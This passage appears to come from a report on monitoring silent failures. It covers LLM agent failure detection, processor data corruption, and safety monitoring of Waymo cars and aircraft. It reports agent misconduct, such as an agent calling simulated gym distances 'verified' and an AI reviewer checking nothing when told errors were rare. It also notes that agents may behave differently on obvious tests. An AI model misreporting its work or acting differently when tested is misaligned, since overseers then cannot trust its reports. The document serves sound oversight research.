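The calculations above assume that each outcome is immediately marked right or wrong. Usually it isn't, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as the variety of tool calls used in the meltdown measure described earlier.

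*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) combined such signs with Page's rule. A small network learned from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, including its text, its tool calls and the time it took. The monitor added up the network's prediction errors. It took less than a millisecond per step and needed no examples of failure. Dubey tested it on 2,823 runs, many of which included deliberately introduced faults.

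When a run continued for at least nine steps after the onset, the cumulative monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor without a memory. The difference was 9 points when three steps or fewer remained. In a collection of runs from another project, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the onset, and neither monitor detected any of those. Only 7% lasted nine steps or more, and the cumulative monitor detected half of them. At a setting meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it detected about 5% of all the failures, which is no better than flagging runs at random.

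The monitor also had to be calibrated to the normal behaviour of a particular agent. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, it raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again after recalibration. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for change detection on deployed models and lists what can shift around them, including users' prompts, search systems, tools and refusal rules. Each planned change to these may require a new baseline, and the monitor is least dependable just after an update, when a sudden failure may be most likely.

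*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the same theory within single answers, to find the token at which a model begins to make things up. Given the information in the signals, the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of onsets, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Invented passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so many alarms would come after the passage had ended. Itkin attributes most of the gap between the actual and shortest possible delays to weak scoring of individual tokens, which adding up scores over more tokens does not fix.

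### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A language model can also read an agent's log and judge each step. *Locating Hidden Failures* tested how well this works on real mistakes, using 2,518 runs: 1,851 tasks in a computer terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. People marked the first mistake in each run, counting a step as wrong only if the agent could have known better at the time.

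After its first mistake, an agent still completed the task in about 30% of runs. Mistakes also came in groups. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. This gives a monitor more evidence within a failing run, but it violates the assumption that steps are independent. A monitor that counts wrong steps can raise an alarm because of one bad run, even when the agent's other runs are no worse than before. Counting failed runs instead avoids this but delays detection.

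Six general-purpose models then tried to find the first mistake in the failed runs.

| Type of task | Best model, exact step | Best model, within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 27% | 49% |
| Terminal | 32% | 54% |
| Biological data | 63% | 84% |

The failed biological runs averaged about 12 steps, compared with 28 and 35 for the others. The models also read complete runs. A live monitor's task is probably harder because it would not see the later steps, which often make an earlier mistake obvious. But a monitor that points to roughly the right part of a run is still useful to a person investigating it.

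The researchers also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of the labelled runs. It located first mistakes better than the much larger general models, including in biological tasks, which it had not seen in training. They then used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data.

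The result on terminal tasks is impressive for such a small model, but with only 89 tasks, the gain amounts to seven or eight more successes. On software repair, a general model used in the same way reached 77.4%, almost as high as Scout's score. Choosing among finished attempts also doesn't prevent the damage a bad one can do. If one of five attempts deletes a shared file, selecting another attempt does not restore the file.

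### Which controls reach which errors

A monitor may not need to find the first mistake if something else in the log reveals the error. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs for such evidence. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

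For each run, Claude also judged which controls could have seen the error and reached it.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed before the run starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites | 43% |
| A rule that stops runs without progress | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
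| Human review | 33% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the percentages show only how often each control might have had a chance to catch the mistake. A separate judge could have seen the decisive evidence in 74% of the runs, but the judges in *Locating Hidden Failures* often missed the mistake even when they had the whole log. The better-supported conclusion is that a judge should receive the original evidence, not just the agent's account of it.

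Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief and got stuck again. Dubey had more success by returning flagged runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and continuing from there. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%.

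Some failures occur outside the agent. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of one system and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A plain text search found every case, but a judge of the agent's reasoning could easily miss them.

### Whether agents notice failures themselves

An agent sees every result its tools return, so it is well placed to notice when a tool fails. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In most trials, one tool call failed. The failure was either loud, meaning the tool returned an explicit error message, or quiet, meaning it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

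| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 26.8% |

In the last row, where the tool had worked, agents still reported a problem in about a quarter of trials, so some of their reports about wrong values were probably right by chance. Telling two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected did not improve their detection of quiet failures, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

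Models that reason at length before acting detected failures 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, though they changed their next action more often. Both kinds completed the task equally often. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, and one reasoning model had trouble with the tool format, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. But it counts against the assumption that more reasoning makes an agent better at detecting bad data.

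Agents seem to be worse at noticing their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that they noticed them in only about one run in seven when no error message prompted them. The software agents overlooked the first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, but still solved 72% of those tasks because a failing test alerted them later. Agents in the terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. External feedback that shows whether a repair has worked therefore appears to be more useful than self-criticism alone.

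None of this shows what happens after a long period without failures. Kraishan's faults typically occurred at the third step of a run, before the agents had a long record of reliable tool use. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) varied a tool's failure rate from one call in five to one in 10,000 and measured how many words a model used to explain each failure. When models had to explain a failure immediately, the average word count rose as failures became rarer and then levelled off, but this pattern was not statistically distinguishable from a flat line (p = 0.81).

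Mao's exploratory study used three small models, and longer explanations are not necessarily better. Sessions lasted at most 50 calls, so the rarest failures never occurred by chance, and Mao had to plant them after an artificial history of successes. It is still unclear whether agents become complacent about reliable tools, as people do about reliable automation.

### AI reviewers and stated error rates

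*Counting the Bandages* comes closer to an answer for AI reviewers. Besides the reviews described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked 40 draft financial briefs, each with nine figures. The instructions gave the error rate as 3%, but 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure.

The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the 40. When the instructions gave the true rate, it checked every brief and no errors remained. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

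Unlike the people in the search experiments, this reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, and missed errors only when it did not look. The experiment does not show whether AI reviewers also overlook rare errors during a search, because it included almost no wrong drafts at low error rates. It also tested only one model.

An error rate based on months of good work may become false the day after the owner writes it into the instructions. The harness can avoid this problem by requiring a minimum number of checks, whatever the reviewer expects. In the same experiment, a single lookup per brief caught about a third of the wrong drafts. If a persistent failure put a wrong figure in every brief, one compulsory lookup per brief would reveal it after about three briefs, with a ninth of the work of checking everything.

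### How many alarms are false

When failures are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures the monitor catches and $f$ the share of good runs it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The next table applies this to monitors from the studies above. The data for the two judges of software runs contained about as many failed runs as good ones, so the judges' false alarms looked less serious than they would in ordinary use.

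| Monitor | Failures caught | Good cases flagged | False alarms per real one if 1% fail | The same if 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software runs | 82% | 55% | 66 | 670 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software runs | 32% | 17% | 53 | 540 |
| Dubey's cumulative monitor | 54% | 17% | 31 | 310 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, in Dubey's tests | 55% | 5% | 9 | 95 |
| Dubey's recalculation of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 79 |

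The last row shows results for a simple program that recalculates each total in an agent's answer from the data its tools returned. It raised no false alarms on 63 good runs, but by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. If one run in 1,000 fails, that rate would have to be below 0.06% for at least half of the alarms to be real. Showing that would take about 5,000 good runs without an alarm. Such programs also work only where there is something definite to recalculate.

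False alarms add up when a monitor checks every step. Itkin's detectors raised a false alarm about once in 100 tokens, or roughly once per answer, since the average answer had 120 tokens. Similarly, if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would interrupt it ten times a day.

People have to check these alarms, and Partnership on AI warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its operators. Suppose GPT-5.5 judged 1,000 software runs a week, of which ten had failed. It would flag about 550 runs, and checking them at ten minutes each would take a person about 90 hours. Only about eight of the flagged runs (1.5%) would be real failures. If people missed rare failures as often as volunteers in the luggage experiment missed rare targets, they would dismiss two or three of the eight. A monitor is most useful to the people checking its alarms when real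 failures are common among the runs it flags.

Raising an alarm only when two monitors agree would remove many false alarms. If Dubey's cumulative monitor and the Gemini judge made independent mistakes, this rule would flag fewer than 1% of good runs, but also only 30% of failures. The share of failures flagged could be even lower, because the two are better at detecting different kinds of failure. In Dubey's tests, the judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases.

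An owner can also apply Page's rule to the number of alarms, without investigating each one. This works well for a total breakdown. With the Gemini judge, the share of flagged actions would jump from about 5% to 55%, and the sum would reach its threshold after about 12 actions. But in the earlier example, where the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of flagged actions would rise only from 5.2% to 5.7%. The information per outcome would fall from 0.0141 to about 0.0002, so the expected delay would grow from 820 outcomes to about 59,000, or two months of the agent's work.

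## How machines and computers are checked for hidden failures

Engineers in other fields were dealing with silent failures long before the owners of AI agents were. A shutdown valve on a gas pipeline, for example, may stay open for years because it only needs to close in an emergency. If it rusts open, gas keeps flowing and no alarm goes off. The operator doesn't learn about the failure until somebody tests the valve or an emergency comes.

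### Equipment that waits for an emergency

A *proof test* operates such equipment on purpose to see whether it still works. Suppose hidden failures have a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, and a test every $\tau$ hours finds any failure, which the operator then repairs. At time $t$ after a test, the chance that the valve has failed is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, or about $\lambda t$ while this is small. An emergency can come at any moment, so the chance that the valve fails to close is the average over the interval:

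$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

If $\lambda$ is one failure per million hours and the operator tests once a year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044, so the valve would fail in about one in 230 emergencies. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* explains that this number is also the average share of time the valve spends in a failed state, here about 38 hours a year. Individual valves differ greatly from that average, since most have no failed hours in a given year, while one that fails stays failed for about six months before the next test.

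Nearly all the tests find nothing. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, where the failure rate $\lambda$ is two per million hours, about 56 yearly tests pass before one fails. An untested valve would have a 41% chance of being stuck after 30 years, so testing is useful even if 30 clean tests might make an operator think it was a waste of money.

A second valve on the same pipe greatly reduces the risk if the two fail independently. With $\lambda$ at one per million hours again, the chance that both have failed is $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, or about one in 39,000. This is a third more than the square of $\lambda\tau/2$ because the operator tests both valves on the same day, and both are most likely to have failed just before the test. But if a tenth of failures have a shared cause that disables both valves, the chance rises to about one in 2,200, and shared causes account for about 95% of it. Similarly,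 a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### Tests that miss some kinds of failure

The formula assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this means that the test conditions are identical to those of a real emergency, the test reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. Valve Magazine (2017) estimates that a test that only confirms a valve can move all the way is typically about 70% effective. Such a test would miss, for instance, a valve that closes completely but still leaks.

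Suppose the yearly test reveals 90% of failures and the rest stay hidden until the operator replaces the valve after $T = 20$ years. The two groups have different intervals, so their contributions add up to

$$0.9 \times \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{\lambda T}{2} = 0.0039 + 0.0088 = 0.0127.$$

The untested tenth of failures now causes more than two thirds of the risk. The next table compares two ways to reduce it.

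| Test programme | Risk from tested kinds | Risk from untested kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, reveals 90% | 0.0039 | 0.0088 | 0.0127 |
| Monthly, reveals 90% | 0.0003 | 0.0088 | 0.0091 |
| Yearly, reveals 95% | 0.0042 | 0.0044 | 0.0085 |

Twelve times as many tests achieve slightly less than one better test a year.

Operators often cannot run a full test more frequently, because closing the valve stops the plant. They may instead move the valve partway to check whether it is stuck. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives an illustrative case of a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. Adding a partial test every three months cuts the average chance of failure from 0.032 to 0.015. But 0.014 of the remaining 0.015 comes from faults the partial test cannot reveal, so even hourly partial tests would hardly reduce it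 further.

Checking an agent's reports only for familiar errors, such as wrong totals, is a partial test. Suppose an agent works for a year and has a persistent failure once in 1,000 days on average, and the reviewer never looks for a tenth of these failures. With weekly checks, the agent is in a failed state about 2.1% of the time. Daily checks reduce this only to 1.9%. If the reviewer keeps the weekly checks and also redoes one of the agent's tasks from scratch every three months, the share falls to about 0.8%, provided that this thorough review catches every failure the weekly checks miss.

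### Processors that miscalculate

A valve can be tested by checking whether it stops the gas. A computer processor is harder to test because it performs billions of operations a second, and a faulty one may get nearly all of them right. A faulty processor can also keep running and return a wrong result without an error message, which is called *silent data corruption*, although programmers usually assume that a broken processor will crash.

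In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) describe a processor at Meta that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24. As a result, rows went missing from a database. Such faults can depend on the exact numbers in a calculation, as well as on voltage, temperature and age. In one experiment, the team ran the same calculations on a device every day for six months. The device passed about 180 daily tests in a row, then failed at the end of that period.

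In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines at Google, and called them "mercurial". They also reported that small changes to a program can greatly alter how often such a core goes wrong. A machine that has been reliable with one version of a program may therefore not be reliable with the next.

More recent counts are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres silently miscalculates, and Dixit and colleagues report about the same rate. The median faulty processor in Google's tests produced a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking, so a short test would usually pass it.

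Google tests new machines for a few days after installing them. On one widely used type of server, these tests found only 12% of the machines that turned out to be defective. Later tests, during idle time or repairs, found another 29%, and checks that programmers had built into their own software found 10%. Crashes and other suspicious events revealed the remaining 49%. For example, if at least 80% of a machine's system crashes happen on one core, and they occur in several different parts of the code, the core is probably defective. More than 70% of the cores that this rule picked out silently corrupted data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. A fault that silently corrupts data can thus also cause visible problems elsewhere, and an agent's owner could similarly look for crashes or complaints that cluster on one server, tool or user.

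Google's engineers also repeatedly overestimated how thorough their tests were. A set of tests would find fewer and fewer defective chips over time, which suggested that few remained, but further testing then found many more. The count had fallen only because most of the defective chips those tests could detect had already been found.

### Long tests out of service and short tests at work

Dixit and colleagues at Meta compared two ways of testing machines already in use, on a large set of faults from one family of processor defects. Fleetscanner runs tests lasting minutes while a machine is out of service for maintenance. Ripple runs tests of at most a few hundred milliseconds alongside the machine's normal work.

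| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detected faults it could find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this method found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both could find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Ripple was much faster because it did not have to wait for maintenance. Fleetscanner tested each machine every 180 days on average (Meta, 2022), so a fault could corrupt data for months between tests. But some faults appeared only under the longer, more intrusive tests. Others appeared only when a processor kept switching between tests and ordinary work, which no out-of-service test reproduced. Meta concluded that it needed both methods. The percentages differ for other kinds of defect. They also count only faults that at least one method found, so neither method's true coverage is known.

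By 2025 Meta had shortened the Fleetscanner interval to between 45 and 60 days. Meta (2025) also describes a newer method that, much like Google's rule, looks for errors in ordinary software that cluster on one core. It runs no tests and outperformed the test-based methods by 41%.

Another approach is to repeat some of the real work. *Orthrus* (2025) reruns selected operations on a different core and compares the answers. It caught 87% of deliberately introduced corruptions with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four, and added 2% to 6% to the applications' running time. It needs no list of known faults, because the second core supplies the correct answer.

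### Faults during AI training

Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare faults happen regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two for Gemini. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), training also pushes chips so hard that it can activate defects that would probably have passed the factory's stress tests.

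Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption, and trained the same models on them and on healthy machines. Engineers usually monitor training by watching the *loss*, a measure of the model's prediction error. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to that on a healthy one, although the models' internal numbers were drifting apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to diverge. When the team trained an existing model further on a set of questions, the loss on another machine jumped near the end of training. The finished model answered none of the test questions correctly, while the model trained on a healthy machine answered 91% correctly.

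Close observation could also hide the fault. When the researchers compared results after every part of the calculation, the chips spent more time waiting and ran less intensively. One machine made errors very rarely under these conditions, but made them at every step when the researchers compared results less often.

A simple alarm for impossible values would miss most of these errors. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faults in an NVIDIA chip and found that only 1% of the silent corruptions produced an infinite or not-a-number (NaN) value, while the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

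Finding the faulty machine can take longer than noticing the fault. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta on about 32,000 chips. Only 37 (5.5%) came from silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta now runs a short, exactly repeatable piece of training on suspect servers and looks for any whose results differ.

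Researchers are also trying to limit the damage from silent data corruption while training continues. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious updates to a model and repeat the latest step when they find one. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) protect the calculations in which errors do lasting harm, which adds 1.7% to 6.8% to the running time. Both teams worked with small models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. At full scale, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta cut the rate of training failures on its new AMD chips to less than half its peak by resolving several kinds of fault, including silent corruption.

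### Failures that arrive on a schedule

Some software failures happen after an exact running time, whereas nobody can predict when a particular chip will begin to miscalculate. In 2015 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous electrical power. Each generator's control unit had an internal counter, and the unit switched to a safe mode when the counter overflowed. The 248 days fit a common design in which a 32-bit counter records hundredths of a second and overflows after $2^{31}$ of them, or 248.6 days.

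The 787 had four main control units so that the failure of one would not matter much. But AVweb's *FAA Mandates 787 Electrical Reboots* quotes the FAA's warning that if all four had started at the same time, they would all shut down together. The fault posed no risk of a shutdown for the first 248 days after the units started, then made one certain. A flawless record of 247 days would have given no warning of this, but an engineer who read the code could have calculated the date in advance.

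A Patriot missile battery had a fault that grew with running time. In February 1991 the battery, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO, the congressional audit office, traced the failure to the way the software kept time. It counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the version stored in 24 bits was slightly too small, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million counts, the error was

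$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}.$$

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong area. The error had grown steadily since the battery started, but it did no harm while it was small enough for the missile to appear within the area the radar searched. GAO estimated that the error became too large after about 20 hours.

The designers had not expected anyone to run a Patriot battery for days without a break. A few days before the attack on Dhahran, the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

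### When a restart helps

Switching either system off and on again would have reset its clock. FAA (2015) ordered airlines to do this repeatedly on the 787, as a temporary measure. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the order with a requirement to install new software.

A preventive restart reduces failures only if the hazard rate rises with running time. The Weibull curve from earlier makes this precise. If an operator restarts a system every $r$ hours and each restart makes it as good as new, the expected number of failures per hour is about $r^{k-1}/s^k$, as long as failures are rare. Halving the interval therefore multiplies the failure rate by $2^{1-k}$:

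| Hazard during a run | Effect of restarting twice as often |
|---|---|
| Rising ($k = 2$) | Half as many failures |
| Constant ($k = 1$) | No change |
| Falling ($k = 0.6$) | 32% more failures |

When the hazard falls over time, restarts do harm because they keep returning the system to its riskiest period. It is still uncertain which row describes AI agents. Zhao's small model made fewer arithmetic errors when it started the second half of a long problem afresh, which favours restarts for such work.

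A restart also helps only if it clears the cause of the failure. It would clear leaked memory or a long conversation full of crisis emails, but not a bad policy in an agent's saved notes. Wu's assistant would still have had its HEARTBEAT.md file after a restart. Restarting can also cause a failure, as some Claude Code users found in 2026 when they returned to an old session after a long break. An owner with many copies of an agent should restart them at different times, so that a fault tied to running time or to the restart itself does not stop them all at once.

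### What carries over to AI agents

Valve operators can use $\lambda\tau/2$ because they have a figure for $\lambda$. Rausand and Lundteigen describe handbooks that pool failure records from many similar pieces of equipment. By the rule of three, showing that $\lambda$ is below one per million hours takes three million hours without a failure, which 342 valves can accumulate in a year. 10,000 copies of an agent would reach the same total in 300 hours, but a company may change the agent's model or harness every few weeks, whereas a valve design may stay the same for 20 years.

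The coverage of a test is even harder to establish. In HSE's example, the engineer lists the ways a valve can fail, gives each a rate and marks the ones the test reveals. One entry, "other unknown failures", accounts for more than a third of the total rate. For an agent, that entry would probably cover many more kinds of failure, and nobody knows what rate to give it. Planting errors does not help estimate that rate, because people can only plant errors they have thought of.

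Comparing two calculations works well for checking processors because two fault-free chips given the same program and inputs can produce identical results. Two runs of an agent usually differ even when both are good, so a difference is weak evidence of a fault. The method still suits the parts of an agent's work that have one right answer, such as the totals that Dubey's program recalculated.

Ripple may be the most useful method to adapt for agents. Every hour, an owner could slip a small task with a known answer into the agent's normal queue, so that it passes through the same harness, tools and servers as the real work. This would reveal a total breakdown within about an hour while adding little work. The tasks would have to vary and look like ordinary ones, because an agent might treat an obvious test differently. They would also have to include the awkward conditions of real use, such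 as a long-running session or a late delivery. Otherwise they would have the same weakness as the Patriot's short test runs.

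## How self-driving cars, aircraft and medicines are watched in service

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medicines expect some failures to appear only after release, so they make companies keep looking for them. An operator can test a shutdown valve by closing it, but nobody can test a car by sending it into a fatal crash, and no affordable trial of a medicine is large enough to find every rare side effect.

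### How many miles would show that a car is safe

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

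A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has almost reached the first of these distances. It reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, whoever was at fault, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In August 2026, a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The national death rate is also a poor comparison for taxis that have driven mostly on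 city streets in places with little snow. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a reliable one.

### Less severe crashes as earlier evidence

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates much faster. By the same formula, about 4 million miles without an injury would show a human-level injury rate. Waymo's cars do injure people, but they have now driven enough miles for a direct comparison with the human injury rate. The numbers below are calculated from Waymo's published reductions relative to human drivers on similar streets.

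| Crashes over 271 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found reductions when it studied about 50 million driverless miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the institute reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

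This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on these streets, but weaker evidence about deaths, because the reduction depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A rare fault could also be deadly without noticeably changing the injury total. In 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, announced a recall because Waymo's cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, a hazard that few ordinary miles test for.

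*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the post recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The conservative Bayesian methods described earlier take the same approach.

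All of these comparisons require a count of miles as well as crashes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the US had 9.4 incidents with injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Their mileage more than tripled, so the total number of incidents nearly doubled even though the rate fell. Researchers can calculate such rates only for companies that publish their mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out.

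### What a software update does to the record

Waymo's totals combine every software version it has used because, the company explains, smaller groups would give less certain results. This is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety, but the newest version may have driven only a small part of those miles. Suppose an update covers 16 million miles in its first month. At Waymo's average rates, the cars would have about 11 injury crashes and 0.2 serious ones. If the update doubled both rates, the company might notice the extra injury crashes by the end of the month, but probably not the change in serious ones.

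In 2025, an update to Waymo's self-driving software caused a failure that did not show up in crash figures. The cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature did no harm until the update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it.

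Waymo began using the new version widely in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating why the cars were passing more school buses. They finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The cars had received 12 traffic citations by then but had not hit anyone.

Waymo's update may not have fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (November 2026) reported that most of the incidents known to NHTSA had happened after the update. The regulator is investigating whether the update was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes. Either way, a year of evidence about the updated version was more useful than the company's confidence when it finished the update.

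Identical software also makes failures cluster, because the cars in a fleet can all make the same mistake at the same place. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways once on 11 April 2026, five times on 19 April and seven times on 18 May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Human drivers usually misread road closures one at a time. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, changed its software and began to return to them in late June.

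In November, three more Waymos entered a construction zone near San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from the state's freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so the department acted on near misses. A change in the state's rules that April had given it new enforcement tools for such cases (California State Assembly, 2026).

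### Why aircraft makers argue from design

Aviation regulators based their target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours on older accident records. These suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth due to faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and they divided that rate equally among them.

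The 1993 reliability arguments explain why nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate what the design makes of those failures. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, any one of which is enough, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

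If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, the chance rises to about one in 100,000. The Boeing 787's identical counters could have caused this kind of shared failure. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. They require stricter development methods for software whose errors would do more harm, and do not accept a calculated failure rate for software errors.

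An argument that a design is safe can fail if one of its assumptions is wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

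### Counting engine shutdowns

Engine failures are frequent enough to measure. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, so a single shutdown rarely causes an accident, but it is a step towards losing both. Regulators use the shutdown rate to decide how far from an airport each combination of aircraft and engine may fly. US rules set these limits for the worldwide fleet:

| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Maximum shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours |
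|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 |
| 3 hours | 2 |
| More than 3 hours | 1 |

At the permitted limit of two shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours, the chance that either of an aircraft's two engines stops in a given hour is 0.00004. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 0.00006. Multiplying them gives about one double failure in 400 million flight hours, if the aircraft is always three hours from an airport and the engines fail independently. That rate is too low to measure directly, but 250,000 engine hours, the minimum service experience for one route to approval, would produce about five single shutdowns at the permitted limit, enough for a rough check of the single-shutdown rate.

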